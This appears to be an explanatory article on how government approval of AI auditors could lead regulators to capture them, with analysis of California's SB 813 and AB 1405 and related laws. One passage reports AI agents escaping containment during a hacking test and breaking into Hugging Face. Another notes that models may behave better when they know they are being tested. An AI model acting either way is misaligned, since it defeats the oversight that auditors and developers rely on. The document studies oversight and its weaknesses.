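# Regulatory capture of independent AI auditors through government approval

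## Who audits advanced AI, and what government approval adds

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI systems or examines the safety practices of the company developing them. An AI auditor is an evaluator that checks a developer against a stated standard, law or policy and reports a conclusion. So far, the developer's permission has mattered most to both, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without it. In 2026 some governments, including California's, also began to decide who may carry out an audit or whose audit counts. An auditor that needs official approval to sell its work has a reason not to displease the officials who grant it. If that influences what the auditor publishes, the regulator has captured the auditor.

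### Evaluation and audit

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that in a typical evaluation, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer or help with a biological weapon. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying, and some examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model. After seeing the results, the developer may make the model refuse certain requests before release, or withhold the model.

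An audit needs a standard set before the work starts and a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Measuring how good a model is at hacking is research, and any result is informative. An auditor would instead check whether the company put in place the safeguards that its own policy requires for a model that good at hacking, and a finding that it didn't would be bad news for the company.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI systems, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. When people started to call it an auditor, METR publicly replied that it had audited neither model and described the exercises as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and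 nobody formally expected its findings to affect the decision to release. Its access was also too limited for an audit. With GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and had no access to the version released to the public.

Over the past year, METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company describes the dangers its models pose, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

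Even a proper audit of an AI system relies on a young science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR how hard it is to draw conclusions from test results that hold outside the test. Evaluators also worry that models notice when they are being tested and behave better. An auditor therefore has to judge how much a test proves and how bluntly to say so. Outside pressure, if there is any, can influence that judgment without anyone falsifying a number.

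Making evaluation a legal duty also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade the company to make deeper changes.

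### What an evaluator needs from others

An evaluator can hire its own experts, but it depends mostly on others for access, money, credibility and legal standing, and whoever supplies these gains some influence over it.

The auditee, the developer under assessment, grants auditors access, on terms that vary widely. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Such people are usually called embedded evaluators. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

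Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. But OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and it chooses which staff the team may speak to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites that last condition in criticizing the whole scheme. Outside such arrangements, an evaluator may get only days with a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release but received four. According to NPR, the voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

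This dependence already seems to make evaluators careful. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that unnamed evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a first-hand account from Rif Saurous, who works at METR and told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies. Neither pointed to a finding that an evaluator had suppressed.

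Auditors' funding comes from different sources. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, the European Union's AI regulator. By contrast, Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consulting firm, for embedded evaluation, and another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. Anthropic says that in the long run, the money should come from pooled or government sources.

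Auditors also have trouble establishing their credibility. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the top AI companies. The spouse of one lead investigator of a serious incident at OpenAI later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though METR said this happened after the investigation had ended. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects more broadly that the same names recur across the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, the field's industry group. Many of those organisations grew with money from the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic network with a strong interest in catastrophic risk from AI. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR in the auditors'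 defence that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. That is fair, but it doesn't help the public decide whom to believe, whereas government approval might.

Evaluators most lack legal standing, meaning a right of access and some consequence when they find problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates for outside evaluation would change this.

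### The field in late 2026

Andrew Freedman estimated in an NPR interview that the world has a few dozen AI evaluation organisations. He heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed AI auditors. Most of the evaluators close to the leading developers are nonprofits, but some are startups or large consultancies.

Independent AI auditors are growing fast from a low base. METR, with fewer than 50 full-time staff, announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months (CNBC, 2026), compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. This comparison slightly overstates the growth, because the $71 million was pledged, while the 2024 figure counts contributions that METR reported to the tax authorities. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how models perform on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year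 and raised $40 million.

Much of the new demand followed an incident in July, when AI agents (systems that act on a computer with little supervision) escaped containment during a test of their hacking skills at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to report on the incident. METR took no payment. According to Mother Jones, the investigators initially had two days on site, later extended to six, and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents.

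In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed outside evaluators. More than 200 researchers and evaluators then signed a letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions include full editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings. They are meant to prevent interference by the companies being evaluated.

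The American federal government's contribution was a single page. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they do what people intend)
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
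- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge, as the National Law Review points out, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not name an auditor, set qualifications for one, create a government certification or require anyone to publish an audit. It says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

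The companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of 2026, and an oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). So for now, each company decides who counts as its auditor.

### The forms of approval

A public body can take over that decision to varying degrees. Five forms of approval range roughly from the least control over the auditor to the most, though a law may combine them.

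The mildest form of approval is a public register, a list of auditors who do this work. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, creates a register of auditors that assess AI systems for compliance with state law and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. If the state removes an auditor from a register that is only a list, the auditor loses some publicity and reputation but can keep working. If the law reserves certain audits for listed auditors, the auditor loses that work as well, and the register is in effect a licence, even if the law doesn't call it one.

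When designation is voluntary, an auditor can work without it. SB 813, which Newsom signed with AB 1405, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, or IVOs, which California's Government Operations Agency designates. An auditor that loses its designation may still test models for any client willing to hire it, but it loses whatever weight the law or the market attaches to designation. That loss could be small, but if every large developer came to insist on a designated auditor, an auditor without designation would have few customers left.

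Under a compulsory licence, nobody may do the work without permission. In November, the panel of experts that Newsom convened recommended compulsory licences for IVOs, which the state could revoke from any that lacked independence or technical expertise, CalMatters reports. Licensed IVOs would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These proposals need legislation. An auditor that lost its licence could no longer practise in California, and an organisation that did nothing else there would have to close or leave.

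Accreditation adds an examination of how the auditor works. An accreditation body inspects the auditor's methods and staff against a technical standard, then reinspects them periodically. Outside AI, for example, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which the British government recognises as the national accreditation body, assesses testing laboratories against an international standard for laboratory competence. A laboratory that loses its accreditation can still run tests, but customers and authorities that require accredited results will stop accepting its reports. Accreditation therefore constrains an auditor more when more customers and authorities require it. It is weaker than a licence if nobody requires it, but works like a licence with recurring inspections if the law does.

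The strongest form of government approval is direct appointment, in which the regulator chooses the auditor for each job. The California panel also asked the state to consider this, with officials assigning evaluations so that AI companies no longer hire their own auditors. Under such a system, an auditor that falls out of favour may keep its formal status while the regulator gives the next assignment to another auditor, and there may be no decision to appeal.

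The soft pressure that Saurous described gave the panel a good reason for the idea. Freedman makes the same case for licensing. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask itself "Is my business going to dry up?" before publishing an unfavourable report on a company.

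Government approval can take some of that power away from the company, and its stronger forms give much of it to a public body. Nobody has yet documented a case in which a regulator used that power to silence an AI evaluator. But whether a company or a regulator holds the power, an auditor could lose independence when its income depends on that body's approval.

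## What capture means when the auditor is the one captured

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control over the officials who regulate it. That definition still helps when officials capture an auditor instead, but parts of it have to change.

### The original idea

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for that industry's benefit. The state can compel people, which no company can do, and an industry profits if it can direct that power. Stigler thought industries would often rather control who may enter their market than receive cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The article has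 become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never uses the phrase.

Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. For example, he found that in the early 1930s American states tended to set lower weight limits for trucks where railways carried goods over shorter distances and so competed most with trucks. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this inference too weak. Any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed", in the words of the economist Roger Noll, whom they quote.

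Carpenter and Moss define capture more strictly. It occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that critics could prove wrong, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would grow inclined to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it only records one interested observer's prediction. The claim that approval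 will silence AI auditors is also largely a prediction today.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from the regulation, though less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were removed or completely replaced. A weakly captured auditor might test competently and write mostly complete reports, but never criticise the official test method. A strongly captured auditor might certify models that no honest auditor would pass, leaving people less safe than they would be with no certificate at all.

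### What changes when the regulator does the capturing

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, describe regulation as a relationship among three parties: a regulator, the target of its rules, and an intermediary between them, such as an auditor. Researchers using this framework have studied how targets capture intermediaries and how intermediaries capture regulators. They have paid little attention to capture by regulators, according to *Private regulatory capture via harmonization* (2019).

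The public interest is easier to define when a regulator captures an auditor. People have long argued about what the public interest is in general, and Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes a legislature has passed. An auditor has a narrower duty to give the public an accurate account of what it found, how confident it is and what it could not check. Capture of an auditor by the regulator is therefore a lasting shift in the auditor's work or statements towards the approving body's interests and away from that accurate account.

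Influence alone, however, is much weaker evidence of capture for an auditor than for a regulator. A regulator that takes instructions from an oil company is already failing at its job, but an auditor that follows its approving body's instructions may be doing what the law requires.

Carpenter and Moss also require proof that the captor meant to bend the regulation, but an auditor could withhold criticism without anyone asking it to. Suppose its staff delete a criticism of the approving body because the auditor's approval is due for renewal. The public loses the same information as if an official had demanded the deletion. It makes more sense to ask why the auditor changed its statement than what the officials intended. This makes capture easier to allege, which Carpenter and Moss most want to prevent, so any claim about the auditor's reason needs its own evidence.

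A captured auditor may slant its findings to suit the officials who approve it, which doesn't always mean being lenient towards the developer. An official who wants to look tough may welcome harsh findings. An official who promoted a particular test may want it to look reliable, and one whose government is courting a developer may prefer to hear nothing bad about that company.

### Four relations that are easy to confuse

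An industry can capture its regulator, as Stigler described, even when every auditor stays honest. If AI developers persuade an approving body to adopt a weak audit standard, an auditor can truthfully report that a dangerous model meets it. Replacing the auditors would not help, because the fault is in the standard. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules or enforcement for an industry's benefit "corrosive capture".

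An auditee can also capture the auditor it pays. In theory, reputation prevents this, because an auditor with many clients has more to lose from one scandal than it could earn by covering for one client. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews why this safeguard can fail: outsiders may not be able to tell when an auditor got something wrong, and the fees from one important client can outweigh the auditor's wider reputation. Both problems seem likely in AI, where there are few leading developers and much of the evidence is confidential.

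Writers on AI auditing have mostly discussed independence from the developer. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) counts publicly appointed auditors among the most independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them, and gives its top grade only when someone other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor and the auditor has enforceable rights of access. An auditor could rate very well by either standard while relying on a single public body for its appointment, income and permission to work.

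That reliance creates the third relation, in which the approving body captures the auditor. The closest existing model is what economists call capture by threat. In the usual version, a regulator wants to serve the public but backs down because an industry threatens political or legal retaliation. Here the auditor backs down because the approving body can retaliate by withdrawing approval.

Finally, established auditors can capture the approval rules to keep rivals out. Stigler discussed this in relation to occupational licensing, which is an effective barrier because practising without a licence is a crime. AI auditors could lobby for a rule requiring applicants to have already completed several audits of advanced models, which only existing firms have done. Customers would have fewer auditors to choose from and would probably pay more, even if each report remained accurate.

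Stigler's theory also gives a reason to doubt that AI auditors could get a protective licensing law on their own. He expected a small occupation to struggle to get a licensing law if it works for one industry with few employers, because those employers can easily organise against it. Auditors of the leading AI developers fit that description closely. If they do get one, they will probably have had help from legislators, campaigners or the developers themselves.

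These relations can combine. A developer might complain to officials that a certain auditor is alarmist, and the officials might open a review of its approval. If the auditor then softens its next report, the regulator has captured the auditor, but the developer benefits and may never have contacted the auditor. For a large company, this could be easier than winning over each auditor separately. Investigators who looked only at payments between the developer and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

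Established auditors might also help officials write strict entry rules, and then owe their protected position to those officials. They would have a reason not to criticise the approval scheme, because looser rules would let in competitors. But the fear of losing approval may sometimes also lead an auditor to resist a client's demand for a favourable report.

### What makes an auditor dependent

An approving body's power over an auditor depends on what the auditor would lose without approval. Resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) developed in *The External Control of Organizations*, explains an organisation's behaviour by who controls the resources it needs. The theory suits this problem well because the book's two case studies, on Israeli managers and American defence contractors, both concern control by governments.

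According to Jaquette's *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, an organisation depends heavily on an outside body if it needs a resource to keep operating, the outside body has discretion over who gets that resource, and the organisation cannot get it elsewhere.

A resource's importance depends on how large a share of the organisation's inputs or sales it accounts for, and on whether the organisation could function without it. Nienhüser (2008) stresses in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a resource may be a tiny part of an organisation's costs and still be critical. For example, the application fee for government approval might be trivial, but if the law forbids unapproved audits, an auditor cannot sell audits without that approval.

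An approving body that can reject an auditor for being "unsuitable" has far more bargaining power than one that must accept every applicant who meets a published list of requirements. The second kind is like an electricity supplier, which most firms don't fear, even though they can't operate without electricity, because it can't simply refuse to sell to them.

Alternatives might include approval in another jurisdiction, clients who don't need an approved auditor, or income from something other than audits. METR, which relies mainly on donations, could probably survive losing an approval that would close a firm selling only legally required audits. Large organisations can also better resist immediate pressure and have more time to adapt, according to Pfeffer and Salancik (quoted by Scott and Davis), but few AI evaluators are large.

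Approval dependence is the extent to which an auditor's survival depends on keeping one public body's approval. It is highest when all three conditions hold, and removing any one of them reduces the body's power over the auditor. For example, a compulsory licence gives officials less power over the auditor if they cannot choose whom to license.

The approving body also depends on the auditor. The sociologist Richard Emerson, on whose work Pfeffer and Salancik built, defined one party's power over another as the other's dependence on it. The body's advantage is therefore the auditor's dependence on the body minus the body's dependence on the auditor. There are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world, so a regulator that expelled one of the most capable might struggle to find anyone to do the audits its own law requires. This gives some protection to a leading auditor, but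 little to a small one that officials could easily replace.

The theory suggests two ways a small concession might grow. Nienhüser explains that complying with a demand makes further demands more likely, because the other side takes its success as a sign that it will succeed again. Outsiders who control critical resources also tend to influence who runs the organisation. Because an auditor depends so heavily on approval, its board might choose a director who gets on well with officials. That director may then sincerely prefer cautious reports, and staff may write them without ever feeling afraid.

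Nienhüser judges the theory well supported by evidence, but finds that it does not specify when organisations comply with pressure and when they try to escape it. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry and colleagues, 2013) cites Pfeffer's own worry that the theory had become little more than an "appealing metaphor". High dependence therefore shows that officials could put an auditor under pressure, but finding out whether the auditor gave in requires looking at what it published.

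### Telling capture from accountability

*The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) quotes a description of public accountability as a "hurrah-word", because nobody can be against it. Officials who wanted to silence an auditor would probably call this accountability.

Auditors still need to answer to someone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that they be free from "commercial or political influence" and subject to "credible oversight". Langenbucher proposes accreditation and independence requirements for AI auditors, modelled on the EU's rules for the organisations that assess products against European law. An approving body influences an auditor when it checks the auditor's competence, makes it disclose conflicts of interest and requires it to correct errors, but this influence benefits the public.

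It is tempting to say that officials may regulate how an auditor works but never what it concludes. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it fails in both directions. Officials can enforce a perfectly sensible rule about methods only against their critics. And they may be right to demand a changed conclusion if the auditor made an arithmetical mistake. A better test looks at the effect on accuracy, and asks three questions:

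1. Did the auditor's statements move?
2. Did they move away from accuracy?
3. Did fear of losing approval, or hope of gaining it, move them?

If the answer to all three is yes, and the change lasts, the regulator has captured the auditor.

To answer the first question, an investigator needs something to compare the statements with. Drafts are best, because they show what the auditor cut before publication. Without drafts, the investigator could compare the auditor's reports from before and after it applied for approval, or compare its reports with those on the same model by evaluators who never applied. The second comparison matters for an auditor founded to win approval, because it may have been cautious from its first day. Silence counts as a statement if the auditor would otherwise have published.

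Accuracy is hard to judge in a science this young, where two honest auditors can read the same results differently. Moving from one defensible reading to another doesn't satisfy the second question, but claiming more confidence than the results support does, as does leaving out a failed test or a warning that the auditor still believes. Such omissions can mislead even if every sentence in the report is true.

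The third question will usually be the hardest. An investigator who can answer only the first two knows that the auditor became less accurate, but not whether the regulator was the reason. Internal messages that mention an upcoming renewal would be strong evidence that it was. A pattern in which criticism disappears before each renewal and returns afterwards would be weaker evidence. The investigator also has to rule out other explanations, such as that the auditor learned something new or wanted to please a client.

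Some real distortions fail this last question. In Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak uses "cultural capture" to describe regulators coming to think like the industry they regulate. Auditors who work with officials for years could likewise come to share their outlook, without fearing the loss of their approval. The public might get an equally poor report, but limits on the power to withdraw approval would do little to prevent this, which is a good reason to treat it as a separate problem.

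### Three hard cases

In the first of these hypothetical cases, an approving body withdraws an auditor's approval because of shoddy work. The auditor ran a handful of tests, missed an obvious failure and certified the model. Other auditors hear about it and start testing more thoroughly. Fear of losing approval changed their work, but it made the work more accurate, which is the accountability that approval is supposed to achieve.

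The same withdrawal looks different if the auditor had recently criticised the approving body and equally careless auditors that had not criticised it kept their approval. The body's complaints about the auditor's work might be entirely correct and still be a pretext. The auditor that lost its approval is not captured, since it evidently spoke up. Any capture will appear in the other auditors. If they test more carefully and continue to criticise the body, the withdrawal did no harm to accuracy. If they stop criticising it while their testing stays the same, the withdrawal deterred criticism without improving their audits.

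In the second case, an auditor privately doubts the official test method but certifies models by it. An auditor can do this without being captured. A certificate stating that a model passed a named test is accurate if the model passed. Auditors in any field sometimes apply standards they would have written differently, and a shared standard is useful. The auditor might also keep its doubts private because it is unsure of them or because the evidence is confidential.

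The answer changes if the certificate implies that the model is safe and the auditor believes the test cannot establish that, because the auditor has then left out something readers need. Whether this is capture depends on why it did so. If the auditor used to publish its doubts but stopped when it applied for approval, and its staff discussed the risk of offending the approving body, all three answers are yes. If it never published such doubts for anyone, the case for capture is much weaker. An auditor could avoid the problem by certifying to the official standard and publishing its objections to that standard separately, provided the law and its contracts allow this.

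The third case is an evaluator that is funded entirely by the government but has a legal right to publish without a minister's consent. It would fear losing its funding rather than its approval. The money is critical and there may be no other source, so two of the three conditions for dependence hold. Whether the third holds depends on how freely the government can withdraw the money. But none of the test's three questions can be answered just by knowing that the evaluator is publicly funded. If it regularly publishes findings that embarrass the government, and later evidence supports them, it is not captured.

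However, a right to publish protects only the reports that staff write. If ministers can cut next year's budget at will, staff might avoid studying the government's own AI systems or the official tests it has promoted. Every report they did publish could still be accurate and uncensored, so an investigator would have to find out which subjects the evaluator considered and dropped, and whether fear of a budget cut was the reason.

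## What the approval laws give regulators power to do

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that give California's Government Operations Agency power over who audits AI systems. Under SB 813, designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO) is voluntary. Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may conduct certain audits from 2029. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to buy an audit every year, but the state does not approve auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits and license the organisations that do the most demanding ones.

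No auditor has yet gained or lost approval under any of these measures. The California agency has until 2028 to write the rules for designation and until 2029 to open the register, so for now the legal texts are the best evidence of how much power officials will have.

| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must an auditor have approval? | No | Yes, for covered audits from 1 January 2029 | No | Yes, to assess the very largest developers |
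| Who grants it? | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency | Nobody | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Grounds for withdrawal | At least six, one of them very broad | Any violation of the Act | None | At least six, all of which make revocation mandatory |
| Notice or appeal | The Act requires neither | Written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest removal | Not applicable | The sponsors' summary describes none |
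| Who pays the auditor? | The developer may, if the fee doesn't depend on the result | The developer may | The developer may, if the fee doesn't depend on the result | The developer hires the auditor |
| Who must publish the audit? | Nobody | Nobody | The developer, with redactions | The developer, with redactions, for the yearly compliance audit |

### SB 813: voluntary designation

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its criteria for designating IVOs and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Those procedures have to consider:

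- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the auditor's application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- failure to keep adequate documentation
- conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence of the IVO"
- lapses in cybersecurity

Officials can check some of these against records, such as whether an auditor kept its working papers. The clause on conduct is much looser. It could cover an interview, a blog post or testimony to legislators, because it isn't limited to what an auditor does during an audit. The conduct also only has to raise a doubt about the auditor's objectivity, which is much easier to show than actual bias.

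Suppose an IVO publishes an article arguing that developers can easily game a benchmark the agency has recognised. An official who disagrees could claim that the article casts doubt on the auditor's competence, or that its tone casts doubt on the auditor's objectivity. The word "reasonably" is the auditor's main protection. A court would probably ask whether a sensible person would have these doubts, and well-argued criticism shouldn't raise them. But the auditor would have to pay for the lawsuit, and might have to work without its designation until the court ruled.

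Such a clause is useful because no list can anticipate every kind of misconduct. For example, a firm that sold a client advance notice of its tests might not clearly have broken any other rule, but few people would want it to keep its government approval.

The agency's procedures must take these six matters into account, but the agency can add others. The law also doesn't require notice, a hearing or an appeal before an auditor loses its designation. The agency could include these in its procedures, and an auditor could probably ask a court to review the decision under California's general law on administrative decisions.

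Almost all the criteria for independence concern the developer. An IVO must not depend on the party it assesses for its operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free from that party's control. It must also manage conflicts of interest, which could include an auditor's hopes of winning a state contract. But this requirement applies only to the auditor, not to officials, and no provision protects an auditor's conclusions from the agency.

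Developers will help to shape the criteria, because the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. An auditor may therefore have to satisfy criteria that its own clients helped to write, which is closer to traditional regulatory capture.

The legislature reduced the state's influence in one respect. An earlier draft would have had a state commission write its own audit standards, some for legal compliance and some for more advanced safety practice, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the enacted law, the agency considers existing standards, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Because officials don't write the tests themselves, they have less reason to resent criticism of them.

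An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods and describe any relevant changes to its governance, funding or application, but it doesn't have to include what the IVO found in any audit.

In earlier drafts, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the yearly report would also have covered whether existing evaluation resources and safety measures were adequate. That would have given every IVO a routine occasion to tell legislators that official policy was failing. An IVO can still volunteer this opinion, but because it is optional, an IVO worried about its designation can more easily leave it out.

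Those drafts would also have made designation far more valuable to auditors. In one of them, a developer sued over harm from its model could have raised its certification as an affirmative defence, which could defeat the claim. A later draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, so a court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury can consider it and still give it little weight.

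This matters for capture because it changes what clients lose if their auditor loses its designation. With an affirmative defence at stake, a developer would have had little choice but to leave an auditor that the state had dropped. Now the developer might lose nothing in court by staying, because the law gives the same weight to any audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813, whether or not an IVO performed it. The designation mostly affects an auditor's reputation, at least until customers, insurers or other laws start to require it.

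The drafts also had the state's Attorney General designate certifiers for three-year terms. The enacted law sets no term, so an IVO will not face regular renewal unless the agency requires it.

### AB 1405: a register that works as a licence

From 1 January 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This makes registration a compulsory licence. The Act sets no fine for unregistered people who offer, sell or conduct these audits, although the Attorney General could probably act against them under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

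Registration looks easy to get. An auditor must give its contact details, list the California laws it audits under and any accreditations it holds, briefly describe its services, and provide a standard operating procedure. The Act gives the agency no criteria for rejecting an applicant who does all this. Auditors need registration and can't get it elsewhere, but officials have limited power at this stage because they have little discretion over who receives it.

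The fee could be a bigger obstacle. The law limits it to the reasonable cost of running the scheme, which could be high. *AB 1405* (2025), the California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis of a draft from July 2025, reports the agency's own estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split that equally, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. This is only a rough guide, because the final scheme differs from that draft, the state may pay part of the cost, and more auditors may register. Such a fee would be a significant expense for a small nonprofit but not for a large consultancy.

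Officials have more discretion over removal, since any violation of the Act is grounds for it. Some duties are precise, such as keeping records for at least ten years, not auditing one's own work, and not assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the auditee in the previous 12 months. Others are open to interpretation. Auditors must exercise "independent, objective, and impartial professional judgment" and follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. The field has few settled methods, so an auditor and an official could easily disagree about which standards are appropriate.

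The agency can adopt additional professional standards, and a registered auditor that breaks one violates the Act. Officials could therefore create new grounds for removal after an auditor has registered. They would probably have to follow California's normal rulemaking procedure, which involves public notice and comment. That would make it difficult to adopt a rule unnoticed, including one aimed at a single critic.

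Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. This helps whistleblowers, whom the Act also protects from retaliation by the auditor. But a developer's employee who resented a harsh audit could report the auditor too, and the agency can choose whether to pursue a weak complaint.

Before removing an auditor, the agency must explain its reasons in writing and give the auditor a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal. This is more protection than SB 813 guarantees. However, the agency decides how an auditor may contest a removal, and the Act doesn't require anyone outside the agency to hear the case.

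The Act treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence standards if they follow their profession's own rules. When the agency concludes that an accountant in good standing has broken the Act, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The Act doesn't make clear whether the agency could then remove the accountant anyway. Even so, a large accounting firm has a second regulator reviewing the complaint and a great deal of other business. A specialist AI evaluator has neither, so the Act gives officials more power over the specialist.

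AB 1405 mostly lets the auditor and its client decide whether to publish audit results. The auditor must give the client a report with its results, their basis and any important gaps in its access to evidence, but nobody has to publish it. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The legislature dropped that ban, so any duty of confidentiality will usually come from the auditor's contract.

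### Whether research evaluations need registration

AB 1405 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a developer needs to comply with state law. Most research evaluations of models probably fall outside the Act, because they measure what the model can do, such as how well it can hack, rather than the developer's controls. The drafting history of SB 813, which uses the same definition, supports this reading. An earlier draft covered audits of whether the model itself met legal requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security, and legislators replaced these with audits of the developer's controls.

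Reviews of a company's safety practices are harder to classify. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. A developer therefore needs the controls it uses to follow its framework to comply with state law. If METR checked whether Anthropic had followed its framework, the check could count as a covered audit, even if no law required it and METR did it for free. METR could reply that it was doing research and had drawn no conclusion about legal compliance.

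An evaluator that works on its own initiative could also argue that it is not an AI auditor, because the Act defines one as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party". But the ban applies to any person, not only to AI auditors. Taken literally, it would even stop a developer's own staff from auditing their company's controls. Legislators can hardly have intended that, so a court would probably interpret the ban more narrowly.

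The agency can settle some of these questions by regulation. Until it does, a cautious evaluator might register to be safe. Losing its registration would not stop the evaluator from doing pure research, but could embarrass it in front of funders and developers.

### SB 315: Illinois requires audits but approves no auditors

Illinois's law is the first in the United States to require large developers of advanced AI to undergo yearly independent compliance audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the laws of California and New York, which rely mostly on developers' own disclosures.

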